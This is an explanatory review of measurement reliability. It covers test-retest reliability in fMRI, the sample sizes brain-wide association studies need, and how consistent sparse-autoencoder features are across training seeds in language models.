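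*Precision Imaging for Intraindividual Investigation of the Reward Response* (Mattoni, Wang and colleagues, 2025) filled that gap with the Night Owls Scan Club, a study of four people who were scanned in the evening every three or four days. They completed 44 usable sessions. Each session included two rounds of the monetary incentive delay task and two of a game in which they won or lost money by guessing whether a card was higher or lower than five. Reward tasks already had a poor record for reliability. Demidenko and colleagues had tried many ways of analysing the monetary incentive delay task in samples of 60, 81 and 119 people, and Mattoni and colleagues cite their ICC for the nucleus accumbens, part of the striatum, as below .10.

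Even with the short gap, ICCs in the ventral striatum ranged from about zero to .15. A whole-brain reward signature, similar in principle to the pain signature, did better but reached only about .35. Mattoni and colleagues then split the trials within each run in half. For the striatum, the halves correlated at .61 in the monetary incentive delay task and .48 in the card game. They take this to mean that a run measures the response reasonably well but that the response changes between sessions.

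The evidence for real change is indirect, because two halves of a run also share the same head position and scanner conditions, which could make their results agree with each other but differ from results a few days later. A link between the brain response and something else that changes would be stronger evidence, so the participants rated their mood and alertness. Halfway through each session they also recalled a happy memory while listening to music. Their mood rose by about ten points on a 100-point scale, but the group's brain responses did not change significantly.

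Mood and alertness ratings together explained on average 8% to 20% of the variation in a person's reward response, depending on the task and the measure, and 31% in the best case. Each person had at most 24 runs of each task, and the models used three ratings as predictors. In an ordinary regression, three ratings with no connection to the brain would explain about 13% of the variation in 24 measurements by chance, and only the highest results clearly exceed that.

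Four people are also far too few to estimate a between-person ICC precisely, and some of the statistical models produced no estimate. The study makes it harder to blame low reliability on long gaps between scans, but it can't show how unstable reward responses are in general.

Mattoni and colleagues used multi-echo fMRI and found no systematic improvement in reliability over an ordinary scan. Multi-echo fMRI records several images in quick succession after each pulse, which helps to separate changes in blood oxygen from other changes in the signal. *Striving toward translation* (Elliott, Knodt and Hariri, 2021) had listed it among four promising ways to improve reliability.

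### The shape of a person's activity

Region scores and signatures reduce a brain map to one number. *Brain activation during cognitive control tasks differs substantially between people* (Michon, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compared whole maps instead. The researchers scanned two women for about 12 hours each. Both women did 22 tasks involving cognitive control, which is the ability to act on a goal despite distractions or habits, and repeated each task on a separate day. The researchers calculated 112 contrasts from these tasks. For each contrast, they correlated each woman's two maps with each other and with the other woman's maps.

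On average, two maps from the same woman correlated at .37 and maps from different women at .18. The second figure is typical, since maps from different people correlated at .20 in a larger dataset of 55 people. Because brains differ in shape, one person's maps could look alike for reasons unrelated to mental activity. Michon and colleagues adjusted for differences in anatomy in a separate analysis of each point on the cortex, and responses were still more similar within a person than between the two women.

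The averages hide large differences between tasks. The table gives five of the 22, with the median correlation across each task's contrasts.

| Task | What people do | Same person | Different people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter n-back | Say whether a letter matches the one two places earlier | .65 | .26 |
| Item recognition | Remember four letters and say whether a new one was among them | .42 | .02 |
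| Counter switching | Keep separate counts of left and right arrows | .58 | .42 |
| Go/No-Go | Press a button for every letter except X | .12 | −.07 |
| Inhibit, switch, update | Judge coloured squares while the rules change | .17 | .18 |

For research on individual differences, the most useful tasks have a high number in the third column and a much lower one in the fourth. Item recognition and the letter n-back fit this best. Counter switching also gives repeatable maps, but they are similar in both women, so it is better suited to studying what brains have in common. Tasks with more repeatable maps tended to have maps that were more alike in the two women, and the two columns correlated at .74 across the 22 tasks.

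More data did not guarantee more reliable maps. The women spent at least 40 minutes per session on the last task in the table and less than six on the letter n-back. The analysis may explain the difference. The researchers modelled individual trials only in the last two tasks and whole blocks in the rest, and brief events produce a weaker signal than half a minute of steady effort.

Michon and colleagues had only two participants, so they could not test whether differences between maps are related to differences in ability. Many of the 112 contrasts come from the same task, so the statistical evidence is weaker than 112 independent contrasts would provide. A correlation between maps is a different quantity from an ICC. It measures whether activity has the same layout on both days, even if all of it is stronger on one of them.

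### Reliable differences in a small part of the signal

A measure can be unreliable overall and still contain something reliable. Suppose one property of a brain scan has a variance of 100 across all scans, of which 20 comes from lasting differences between people. Another has a variance of 2, of which 1.9 comes from lasting differences. The first has an ICC of .20 and the second .95. Principal component analysis, the usual way of simplifying complicated data, finds the combinations of measurements that vary most, so it would rank the first property higher and might discard the second.

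Borovykh, Weissenbacher and colleagues (2026) developed an alternative called reliability component analysis in *A low-variance subspace underlies individual differences in resting state fMRI*. The method first finds the combination of measurements for which one person's scans agree most closely relative to the differences between people. It then finds the most reliable combination uncorrelated with the first, and so on. Together, the combinations form a subspace, a small set of directions within the much larger space of possible measurements.

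They used resting-state scans from 999 people in the Human Connectome Project, each scanned four times for 15 minutes over two days. For each of 360 brain regions, they calculated simple statistics, such as the average signal, how much it varied and how closely each reading resembled the one before. They also summarised the connectivity between regions. They fitted the method to 749 people and tested it on the other 250, and ICCs reached .98. When they shuffled the labels linking scans to people before fitting, the ICC dropped to near zero, so the method does not create reliability where there is none. It also produced similar subspaces when run with different random seeds.

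A few of these combinations are enough to identify a person. Borovykh and colleagues took each scan in the test group and checked whether the most similar other scan came from the same person. It nearly always did when they used seven combinations based on the average signal, and it did about 90% of the time with ten based on connectivity. An older method that compares people's full connectivity patterns succeeded only 24.6% of the time on the same data. Yet the ten most reliable combinations together often explained less of the total variance than the first principal component alone.

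Much of this reliability seems to come from the body. Individual combinations predicted brain volume, age, body mass index or blood pressure, and the surface area of a person's brain regions predicted nearly all of the combinations. The average signal in each region identified people best, but it is a poor measure of brain activity without a comparison condition. Borovykh and colleagues also left in signals that researchers normally try to remove, to see where the reliability came from. Head movement, for instance, had an ICC of .84, mostly because it correlates with body mass index, though it overlapped little with the combinations taken from the brain signal.

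These results show that resting-state scans contain very stable differences between people, at least over two days. A researcher looking for signs of depression or memory problems would still have to show that a stable difference reflects something other than anatomy.

### Which measures can researchers rely on?

Brain structure is the safest choice for comparing people. Besides the two datasets above, *The YOUth cohort study* (Buimer, Pas and colleagues, 2020) scanned 17 adults twice, about a week apart, with the protocol of a large Dutch study of children. Reliability was good for structural scans and for scans that trace the brain's wiring from the movement of water. Resting-state and task fMRI were only moderately reliable. Whole-brain measures were generally more reliable than measures of small regions.

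In resting-state connectivity, patterns are also more reliable than single connections. Han and colleagues cite ICCs below .3 for connections between two regions, while Elliott and colleagues cite high reliability for connectivity patterns estimated from long scans. Combining many measurements averages out some of their errors, which is probably also why signatures tend to be more reliable than single regions.

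The location of activity during a task is more repeatable than the amount. Location matters to surgeons, who use language tasks to find areas to avoid when removing a tumour. *Separating the forest from the palm trees* reports on 15 healthy people who did a language task twice, at least three weeks apart. Their maps had a Dice overlap of 77.2%, well above Bennett and Miller's average. The activity was in largely the same places on both visits and differed mostly in how far it spread.

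Individual maps can be repeatable as well if each person spends long enough on the task. In *Precision fMRI reveals densely interdigitated network patches with conserved motifs*, researchers first scanned two volunteers for about twice as long as earlier studies. They split the data in half and compared each half's maps of the lateral prefrontal cortex, a region involved in planning and control. With 30 minutes of data in each half, most tasks gave strongly correlated maps.

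The size of a single region's response is usually the least reliable measure, particularly in the amygdala and the striatum. *Neural responses to children's faces* found that most responses were unreliable, but the response to faces was reliable in the fusiform face area, a part of the visual cortex specialised for faces. Researchers who want to compare people by the size of a response need to measure its reliability in their own task, contrast and population.

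## Why studies linking brains to behaviour need thousands of people

A researcher with a reliable brain measure still has to show that it is related to how people think, feel or behave. A brain-wide association study (BWAS) correlates differences in brain structure or function with differences in cognition or mental health. *Reproducible brain-wide association studies require thousands of individuals* (Marek, Tervo-Clemmens et al., 2022) measured how strong these correlations are and how often they replicate, using three datasets with a total of about 50,000 people. The median brain imaging study at the time had about 25.

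| | Adolescent Brain Cognitive Development (ABCD) study | Human Connectome Project | UK Biobank |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 11,874 | 1,200 | 35,735 |
| Age | 9–10 | 22–35 | 40–69 |
| Resting-state scan per person | 20 minutes | 60 minutes | 6 minutes |
| People in the main connectivity analysis | 3,928 | 900 | 32,572 |

Most of the analyses used data from the ABCD study, which scanned American children at 21 sites. Marek and colleagues kept only children with at least eight minutes of data almost free of head movement. They computed about 11 million correlations between cortical thickness or resting-state connectivity and 41 other measures, including cognitive tests, mental health questionnaires and demographics.

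The median correlation, ignoring sign, was .01. The top 1% were above .06, and the largest that replicated in other children was .16, which accounts for less than 3% of the variation between children. Adjusting for family income, ethnicity and similar factors slightly weakened the strongest correlations.

Even some of these small correlations are due to chance. In a sample of 3,928 people, brain measures with no link to behaviour would have a median correlation of about .01, and 1% would exceed .04. The typical brain measure in the study therefore had no detectable link to behaviour.

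The other two datasets gave similar results. When Marek and colleagues compared equal samples of 900 people, the top 1% of correlations between connectivity and cognitive ability started at .11 in the ABCD study, .12 in the Connectome Project and .09 in the UK Biobank. These values are higher than .06 mainly because smaller samples are noisier. In the Connectome data, correlations with behaviour had about the same range for 86 task fMRI contrasts as for resting-state connectivity.

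### What small studies would have found

Earlier studies had often reported correlations above .2. To see how this could happen, Marek and colleagues simulated many research groups studying the same question. For each of 16 sample sizes, starting at 25 children, they drew 1,000 random samples from the ABCD sample and recalculated the correlations in each.

With 25 children, the 99% interval around a correlation was ± .52. This is close to what statistical theory predicts, since the standard error of a small correlation is about 1/√(n − 1), or .20 for 25 people, and a 99% interval extends 2.58 standard errors each way. Because of the square root, halving the interval takes four times as many people. With 1,000 people the interval is still ± .08, which is larger than nearly all the correlations in the study.

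Two samples can therefore show opposite correlations. Marek and colleagues drew 1,000 groups of 25 children and show two from the extremes. Connectivity in the default mode network, a set of regions that is active at rest, has a significant positive correlation with cognitive ability in one group and a significant negative one in the other.

### How chance produces large published effects

Some samples give correlations that are too high and others too low, so sampling variability alone does not bias the average result. The average of the published results becomes biased when researchers publish only the statistically significant ones. The table shows what standard formulas predict if the true correlation is .06.

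| People in study | Smallest correlation with p < .05 | Chance of a significant result | Significant results with the wrong sign | Smallest correlation with p < .0000001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | .40 | 6% | 21% | .81 |
| 100 | .20 | 9% | 6% | .49 |
| 500 | .09 | 27% | 0.2% | .23 |
| 1,000 | .06 | 47% | under 0.1% | .17 |
| 2,200 | .04 | 80% | under 0.1% | .11 |

In a study of 25 people, a correlation has to reach .40 to be significant, so every significant result is at least six times too large. About a fifth of these results also have the wrong sign, because noise can produce a significant correlation in the opposite direction to the true effect. A second team repeating the study with 25 new people has about a 6% chance of getting a significant result.

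Marek and colleagues found the same pattern in the real data. Even with 1,000 children, at least 75% of the associations that were significant in the full sample did not reach significance. Half of those that did appeared at least twice as strong as in the full sample. When they tested significant associations from one half of the data in the other half, about 5% replicated in samples below 500, which is about the rate expected at p < .05 for brain measures unrelated to behaviour. With 1,964 children in each half, 25% replicated.

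A stricter threshold reduces false positives, but Marek and colleagues found that it also lowered the replication rate. Brain imagers normally use a strict threshold because they run so many tests. With 77,421 connections, a threshold of p < .05 would give nearly 4,000 false positives. But with 1,000 people, a correlation must reach .17 to have p < .0000001 (last column of the table). If the true value is .06, only about three studies in 10,000 will find a correlation that large, and those that do will have overestimated it nearly threefold. In a new sample, the correlation will probably be close to .06 and miss the threshold. Detecting a correlation of .06 with 80% power took 9,500 people with the correction for multiple tests and 2,200 without it.

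Replication falls this much partly because Marek and colleagues counted an association as replicated only if it passed the same threshold both times. A follow-up study of one connection needs no correction for 77,421 tests, and with 1,000 people it would have a 47% chance of success. But a team that believed the first estimate of .17 would recruit only about 270 people, which would reduce the chance to 16%.

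Stronger effects are also unstable in small samples. *Counteracting the overestimation of effect size in mass-univariate brain-wide association studies* (Goltermann, Winter and colleagues, 2026) examined body mass index and grey matter in 3,401 people. The strongest correlation in the full sample was −.19. In random samples of 25 people, the correlation at the same spot in the brain ranged from −.73 to .60. At another spot, body mass index explained none of the variation in the full sample but as much as 43% in one sample of 25.

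Goltermann and colleagues suggest checking effects with cross-validation. A researcher divides the sample into, say, five parts, estimates the effect in four and tests how well it predicts the fifth, repeating this until every part has been tested. The strongest effects began to predict new data consistently in samples of 100 people, while an effect that explained 0.5% of the variation needed 400. Effects from samples of 25 mostly failed the check, whether or not they were real, so cross-validation can show that a study is too small but can't make up for its size.

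### Nine links with personality

*Replication challenges in linking personality to resting-state functional connectomics* gives a recent example. In 2013, Gao and colleagues had scanned 71 people at rest and reported nine correlations between brain networks and either extraversion or neuroticism. In people higher in neuroticism, for example, the amygdala lay on more of the shortest paths through the network. The correlations were between .31 and .41 in size.

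Jajcay, Tomeček and colleagues (2026) tested the nine links in 84 other people. None was significant, the largest was .18, and seven of the nine had the opposite sign.

Gao and colleagues used a significance threshold of 1 in 90, which would be strict for a single test. But they ran about 900 tests on individual brain regions, so about ten should have passed by chance. When Jajcay and colleagues applied the same threshold to their own data, they found seven significant links, all different from the original ones. None of the seven remained significant after a standard correction for multiple tests.

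The new study had a 75% to 95% chance of detecting each original link, but only if the original correlations were accurate. If the true correlation were .16, the largest that replicated in Marek's data, a study of 84 people would have had about a 20% chance of detecting it at that threshold. Jajcay and colleagues also used a different personality questionnaire. They accept that personality may be related to connectivity, but conclude that any link is probably subtler than earlier studies reported.

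Small studies are still common. *Brain Association Studies in 2024* (Wacker, Paul and Scharfenecker, 2026) reviewed 515 studies published two years after Marek's paper. The median sample was 101 people, or 80 in studies that apparently collected new data. Only two of the 399 studies with new data had an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of .10. Even so, 96% of all 515 studies reported at least one significant association. Only 5% had registered a plan in advance, and 81% of these reported a significant association, compared with 97% of the rest.

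### Reliable measures can have weak links too

Unreliable measurement weakens correlations, but it cannot explain most of these results. Cortical thickness has a reliability above .96, and the overall cognitive score in the ABCD study has a reliability of .90. By the attenuation formula, measurement error should reduce the correlation between them by only about 7%. Yet correlations with cortical thickness were also tiny, and on average weaker than those with connectivity.

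Connectivity measurements have more room for improvement, since their reliability was .48 in the ABCD study. Even so, measuring both connectivity and cognition perfectly would raise a correlation of .06 to only about .09. The Connectome Project scanned each person for an hour and reached a reliability of .79, twice the UK Biobank's .39, but its strongest correlations were only slightly higher.

Low test-retest reliability, which Elliott and colleagues found in task fMRI, is therefore a separate problem from weak links between brains and behaviour. A measure can have either problem or both. Better scanners and longer scans can improve reliability, but they cannot raise a correlation above its true value.

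### Studies that can stay small

Marek and colleagues accepted that some brain imaging studies need far fewer than thousands of people. Averaging the connectivity of 25 people gives an accurate group map, and repeated scans of one person can give a precise individual map. They also exempted studies of brain lesions, treatments and changes within the same person. Effects in these studies are often much larger, because an injury or a treatment can change the brain by far more than people ordinarily differ from one another. Comparing each person with themselves also removes the noise from lasting differences between people. For rare diseases, a large sample may be impossible.

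Bandettini (2022), in *Lost in transformation*, complains that the media and even many fMRI researchers took the paper's title as a judgement of fMRI in general. The response to a single event can be visible to the naked eye in one person's scan. Comparing people is harder, and Bandettini thinks this is partly due to the methods. Software stretches each brain image to fit a standard template and divides it into regions. If someone's functional areas lie in slightly different places, this process mixes signals from neighbouring areas and may hide a real link with behaviour. Better alignment might reveal stronger correlations. But Bandettini also allows that the brain activity behind a complex trait may vary a great deal between people, in which case studies would still need large samples.

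### Predicting behaviour from the whole brain

The correlations so far each link one brain measure to one behaviour. Multivariate methods combine thousands of brain measures to predict, for example, a person's cognitive score. In Marek's data, the best multivariate prediction of crystallised intelligence (acquired knowledge, such as vocabulary) from connectivity correlated at .39 with children's actual scores, compared with .16 for the best single connection.

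But a model with so many inputs can fit the noise in its own sample, which statisticians call overfitting. Across the methods and measures Marek and colleagues tried, the models' predictions had an average correlation of .46 with the scores of the children used to fit them, but only .17 with the scores of other children. *Replicability of multivariate brain-behaviour associations depends on clinical profile* (Wang, McPherson and colleagues, 2026) reports an extreme case from the UK Biobank. When the model was fitted to 50 people, the correlation between brain and behaviour was a perfect 1.00 in those people but averaged −.03 in new people.

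In *Multivariate BWAS can be replicable with moderate sample sizes*, Spisak, Bingel and Wager (2023) agreed that studies of single brain measures need large samples but disputed that multivariate studies do. They argued that researchers should never judge a model by its fit to its own training data, and that cross-validation removes the inflation this causes. They predicted age and five cognitive scores from connectivity in the Human Connectome Project. With Marek's algorithm, three of the six predictions reached 80% power and an 80% chance of replication with fewer than 500 people. With a different algorithm, five of the six did so with 75 to 500 people.

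Spisak and colleagues also noted that a model explaining 1% of the variation in a trait needs about 800 people for an 80% chance of replication, while one explaining 2% needs about 400. They would therefore rather look for strong effects in many smaller studies and follow up the promising ones. They worry that demanding thousands of people from the start would discourage new tasks and methods.

In their reply to the paper, Tervo-Clemmens, Marek and colleagues (2023) ran Spisak's code on the ABCD data. They tried to predict each of 32 cognitive and mental health measures from connectivity and, separately, from cortical thickness.

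| People used to fit the model | Predictions that replicated |
|---|---|
| 75 | 0% |
| 500 | 14% |
| 1,000 | 31% |

Each model was tested on a second sample of the same size, so the last row represents 2,000 children in total. Cognitive ability was the easiest to predict, and that prediction replicated with 200 children in each half. The prediction was still about 40% less accurate than in the Connectome Project.

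Tervo-Clemmens and colleagues also argued that cross-validated results can still be inflated. In a competition to detect autism from brain scans, cross-validated accuracy kept rising as teams spent more time with the data, but the models with the best cross-validated scores did worse on data the organisers had held back. Published correlations from multivariate studies have mostly ranged from .25 to .9, which looks more like fit to training data than accuracy in new people. Both groups had also drawn their test samples from the same dataset as their training samples, which makes replication easier than in a new population.

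The two sets of results are compatible. Spisak and colleagues chose traits that brain scans predict fairly well and used hour-long scans of young adults from a single scanner. Tervo-Clemmens and colleagues covered many more traits, with shorter scans of children from 21 sites. A few hundred people can be enough to predict cognitive ability from good data, but even 1,000 are too few for most mental health measures.

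Later studies are consistent with this. In *On the replicability of diffusion weighted MRI-based brain-behavior models*, Kotikalapudi, Kincses and colleagues (2025), from Spisak's group, tested 58 traits using diffusion MRI, which maps the brain's wiring. They report that 21 traits replicated with at most 425 people in each of the two samples. These included half of the stable traits, such as cognitive skills and physical strength, but only 19% of changeable ones, such as emotions. They estimate that a model needing more people than this would explain less than about 2% of the variation, and so might be of little practical use even if it replicated.

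Wang's study, which also used diffusion MRI, needed about 500 people for replicable results. A sample of 487 people with a history of substance use was enough to reach an average correlation of .24 in new people, but it took 1,116 healthy people to reach the same level. Wang and colleagues don't know what causes the difference.

### Choosing whom to scan

Researchers can also make effects easier to detect through their choice of participants. If brain volume shrinks by the same amount every year, age will explain hardly any of the differences in volume among people aged 60 to 62, but much more among people aged 45 to 80. A wider spread of ages gives a stronger correlation, provided the slope and the other sources of variation stay the same.

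Kang, Seidlitz and colleagues (2024), in *Study design features increase replicability in brain-wide association studies*, tested this idea with 77,695 scans from 63 datasets. In the UK Biobank, they compared samples of mostly middle-aged people with samples weighted towards the youngest and oldest. The standardised effect of age on grey matter volume was 60% larger in the weighted samples, which needed fewer than 100 people for an 80% chance of replication. The mostly middle-aged samples needed about 200.

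Age has an unusually strong effect on the brain, so Kang and colleagues also tried the method on cognition, mental health and other measures in the ABCD study. Choosing children with high and low scores strengthened 72% of the associations. For more than half of them, it raised the effect size by a factor of at least 1.4 and cut the number of children needed by a factor of at least 1.8. Researchers could give a cheap online test to a large group and scan only those with extreme scores.

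One drawback is that the correlation in such a sample is larger than in the general population, so researchers have to reweight the data to get the population value. They could also miss a link in which people in the middle differ from those at both ends.

Scanning people more than once had mixed results. In data from an Alzheimer's study, a second scan raised the standardised effect of age on grey matter by 156%, and further scans added little. But in the ABCD study, repeated measurements often weakened the links between brain structure and behaviour. A bad night's sleep can change a child's test score, while grey matter volume stays almost the same. Test scores and grey matter may therefore be related across children without changing together within a child. Common statistical models assume that the relationship is equally strong across children and within a child, so they average the two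 and underestimate the stronger one. Kang and colleagues avoided most of this problem by estimating the two separately.

### More people or longer scans?

A study with a fixed budget can scan many people briefly or fewer people for longer. In *Longer scans boost prediction and cut costs in brain-wide association studies*, Ooi, Orban and colleagues (2025) worked out how the number of people and the length of each scan affect the accuracy of predictions from connectivity.

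Call the number of people used to fit the model N and the minutes of scanning per person T. A prediction has two parts. The first is the average score, which is the same for everyone. Its error variance falls in proportion to 1/N, as with any average. The second is how far a particular person should be from that average, which the model calculates by multiplying the person's connectivity by a set of weights. The error variance of the weights falls with 1/N, since more people give better estimates. The error variance of each person's connectivity falls with 1/T, since a longer scan is less noisy. Because the model multiplies the two, this part of the error falls with 1/NT. The total has the form:

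error = a/N + b/(N × T) = (a + b/T) / N

Here a and b are constants that depend on the trait and the data. Doubling the number of people halves the whole error, but doubling the scan time halves only the b/T part. For example, if a is 1 and b is 20, ten-minute scans give an error of (1 + 2)/N. Researchers could halve this by doubling the number of people or by quadrupling the scan time to 40 minutes. However long the scans were, the error would stay above 1/N.

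The model fitted the real data well, explaining 89% of the variation in prediction accuracy across 76 traits in nine datasets. For scans of up to about 20 minutes, scan time and number of people were nearly interchangeable, but beyond that adding people helped more. In the Connectome Project, 14-minute scans of 200 people predicted cognitive ability with a correlation of .33. Increasing the sample to 700 people raised the correlation to .45, while lengthening the scans to 58 minutes instead raised it only to .40.

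Adding people costs more than adding minutes, however, because each new participant has to be recruited and tested even if the scan is short. Ooi and colleagues compared 108 combinations of dataset, target accuracy and price, with overheads of $500 or $1,000 per person and scanning at $500 or $1,000 per hour. In 85% of cases, the cheapest scan was at least 20 minutes long. On average, 30-minute scans were cheapest, costing 22% less than ten-minute scans for the same accuracy. Scanning for too long wasted less money than scanning too briefly, since even 50-minute scans cost 18% less than ten-minute ones.

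The best scan length depends on the study. With a budget of $1 million and both prices at $500, it is about 35 minutes. If adding a PET scan raises the overhead to $5,000 per person, it is nearly 160 minutes. Connections with deep brain structures, where the signal is weaker, need scans about twice as long as the whole brain does. The estimates for very long scans are less certain because only the Connectome Project had both a large sample and more than 30 minutes of data per person.

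Longer scans reduce the number of people a study needs, but that number remains large. With 30-minute scans, a study needs about 900 people to reach 80% of the highest accuracy possible for a trait, and about 2,500 to reach 90%.

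## Sparse-autoencoder features across random seeds

Retraining an SAE on a frozen model with a new seed is a more controlled repeat than rescanning a person, because only the SAE's training can make the results differ. But the order of an SAE's features is arbitrary, so researchers have to match the features of two SAEs before counting how many they share.

### Matching features

Researchers usually measure the similarity of two features by the cosine of the angle between their decoder directions. The cosine is 1 if the directions are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. Many studies count two features as the same if their cosine is at least .7, which allows an angle of up to about 46 degrees.

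Suppose two SAEs, A and B, have three features each, with these cosines:

| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | .95 | .40 | .10 |
| A2 | .80 | .60 | .20 |
| A3 | .10 | .30 | .35 |

The simplest method matches each feature in A with its nearest neighbour in B, the feature with the highest cosine similarity. A1 and A2 both match B1, A3 matches B3, and no feature matches B2.

A one-to-one assignment pairs each feature with a different partner so that the total cosine is as high as possible. Here the best pairing is A1 with B1, A2 with B2 and A3 with B3, for a total of 1.90. Swapping B1 and B2 would lower the total to 1.55. There are only six possible pairings for three features, but too many to check for thousands. The Hungarian algorithm finds the best pairing without trying them all.

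These two SAEs can look similar or different depending on the score.

| Score | Result for A and B |
|---|---|
| Average cosine with the nearest neighbour | .70 |
| Features whose nearest neighbour reaches .7 | 2 of 3 |
| Average cosine with the one-to-one partner | .63 |
| Features whose one-to-one partner reaches .7 | 1 of 3 |

All of these scores are in use, so percentages from different papers are often not comparable. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports both nearest-neighbour scores and a stricter one-to-one score. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses nearest neighbours but counts a feature as stable only if it has a match in every other SAE. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) uses mutual nearest neighbours, where each feature is the other's best match, and reports results for five thresholds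 from .5 to .9.

### The first results

Early evidence suggested that the random seed had little effect on the features an SAE learned. In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) trained ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty on the smallest version of GPT-2. They compared SAEs from two seeds by nearest neighbours and found that they had learned similar features.

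One exception was a group of SAEs trained "end to end", meaning they learned to preserve the language model's final output instead of reconstructing its activations. With different seeds, these SAEs learned quite different features, apparently because many sets of features could produce the same output. Adding a penalty for changing the activations in later layers made the features similar across seeds.

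The findings changed in January 2025, when two researchers at EleutherAI, a non-profit AI lab, released a study of larger and newer types of SAE. The conference version, *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2026), has the same main figures. The researchers trained TopK SAEs with 32,768 features on Pythia-160M, a small language model, using 8 billion tokens of text. The SAEs received the same data in the same order and differed only in their starting weights.

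Paulo and Belrose use a strict definition of a shared feature. Each feature has an encoder direction, which determines how strongly an input activates it, and a decoder direction, which it adds to the reconstruction. They used the Hungarian algorithm to pair features across seeds, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction. They counted a feature as shared only if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a cosine of at least .7 in each.

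By this definition, the two SAEs shared only 42% of their features. Two SAEs with about 131,000 features, trained on Meta's larger Llama 3 8B model, shared 30%. The matching method made little difference because the Hungarian algorithm matched most features to their nearest neighbour. The cosine similarities formed two clusters, one of close matches and one of poor ones, so the low overlap was not due to many features just missing the threshold.

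Paulo and Belrose trained seven more SAEs on Pythia-160M and compared all nine to test whether features missing from one SAE would turn up in others. About 35% of the features in a typical SAE had no counterpart in any of the other eight. If every feature had the same independent 42% chance of appearing in each new SAE, only about 1% would lack a counterpart. Some features must therefore appear in nearly every SAE and others in almost none. The share of unique features was still falling slowly at nine seeds, but the best-fitting curve levels off above zero.

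### What raises or lowers the overlap

Paulo and Belrose then varied the SAE's settings one at a time. Two SAEs shared a smaller fraction of their features when they had more features in total, or when more features could be active at once. Longer training increased the overlap. The overlap was about the same throughout the model's middle layers but lower in the early layers and the last one.

On GPT-2, SAEs with an L1 penalty also agreed more than TopK SAEs, even at the same sparsity. This helps explain the earlier results, which Paulo and Belrose describe as an overlap of more than 90%. They also point out that the earlier SAEs were smaller, but that is a weaker explanation for the SAE Braun and colleagues studied. That SAE started with 46,080 features, of which about 26,000 were still in use after training, so it was not much smaller than the Pythia SAEs.

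The amount of training data has a large effect. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compares SAEs trained on 5 to 50 million tokens with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. The table gives the results for BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, a Google model.

| Training tokens | Same partner by encoder and decoder | Same partner, and both cosines above .7 |
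|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 67% | 2% |
| 25 million | 80% | 17% |
| 50 million | 83% | 29% |

With 5 million tokens, most features already had a recognisable partner in the reference SAE, but hardly any pointed in nearly the same direction. The middle column may overstate how well the features match, since weakly aligned features could have quite different meanings. In one pair from another type of SAE, the first feature responded to medical terms and the second to mathematical expressions and code. At 25 million tokens, reconstruction was already very close to the reference, but only 17% of the features met the strict definition.

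### SAEs that start from the same seed

Two SAEs can also agree because they began with the same weights. Balagansky and colleagues successfully matched features between neighbouring layers using Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models. Paulo and Belrose learned from the Gemma Scope researchers that every SAE in the collection had started from the same seed, and they think the good matches probably depended on this.

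If two SAEs of the same size start from the same seed, each feature in one is initially identical to the feature at the same index in the other. Training changes the features, but some of this initial similarity may remain. A similar problem arises when comparing two halves of one brain scan, because the results can agree simply because the head stayed in the same position.

Ghosh's SAEs may have had the same advantage. In two of the three matched pairs that the paper describes in detail, the features have the same number in both SAEs (feature 2782, for instance, matches feature 2782). With at least 16,384 features in each SAE, this would be very unlikely by chance, so the SAEs probably started from the same weights. With different seeds, the overlap might have been lower than 29%.

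*Archetypal SAE* describes an SAE whose features must be weighted averages of real activations, and reports that this constraint makes them much more stable. But according to Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, later work by Brzozowski and Chung traced the stability to how the SAEs were initialised and to the metric used to score them.

### Unshared features can still be interpretable

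A feature that appears in only one SAE might be meaningless noise. Paulo and Belrose tested this by having a language model write an explanation of a feature from 40 texts that activated it. The model then used the explanation to predict which of 200 new texts would activate the feature. Half of the new texts activated it, so random guessing would score .50.

The average score was .72, and features that appeared in more SAEs tended to score higher. Still, many features found in only one SAE had high scores. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases and scored .87. The Hungarian algorithm had paired it with a feature for single characters inside longer words, at a similarity of only .10. Paulo and Belrose picked this pair for its contrast, so it isn't typical, but it shows how one training run can miss a feature that people can easily understand. They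 conclude that an SAE is a useful way to divide up a model's activations, not a complete list of the features the model uses.

A good explanation of a feature is weak evidence that the model uses the feature. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested SAEs in which the feature directions or the activation patterns were partly random. These SAEs scored .87 for interpretability, and fully trained SAEs scored .90. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* found that SAEs often score about as well on language models with random weights as on trained ones. A feature can therefore pick out a clear pattern in the text even if the model never learned anything about that pattern.

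### Higher agreement with other settings

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, argue that low overlap is not inevitable. They propose a score called the pairwise dictionary mean correlation coefficient (PW-MCC):

PW-MCC = (1/n) × Σ |cos(aᵢ, bᵢ)|

Here n is the number of features, and aᵢ and bᵢ are the decoder directions of the i-th pair in the best one-to-one assignment. This score is calculated like the third score in the toy example (.63), except that it ignores the sign of the cosine. With more than two SAEs, Song and colleagues average the score over all pairs of SAEs.

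The study covers seven types of SAE, trained with 16,384 features on Pythia-160M and 65,536 on Gemma-2-2B. The table shows five of these types. Gated SAEs compute separately whether a feature is active and how strongly.

| Type of SAE | Pythia-160M | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | .82 | .79 |
| BatchTopK | .77 | .74 |
| Gated | .74 | .70 |
| JumpReLU | .49 | .74 |
| ReLU with L1 penalty | .47 | .57 |

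Song and colleagues' .82 is an average cosine, while Paulo and Belrose's 42% is the share of features that match. The different measures could explain part of the gap, but probably not all of it. In Song and colleagues' comparison of two Pythia SAEs, 83% of feature pairs had a cosine above .58. If only 42% of pairs were above .7, about half of that 83% would have to fall between .58 and .7, which seems unlikely when the average for all pairs is .82. However, Paulo and Belrose also require the encoder directions to match.

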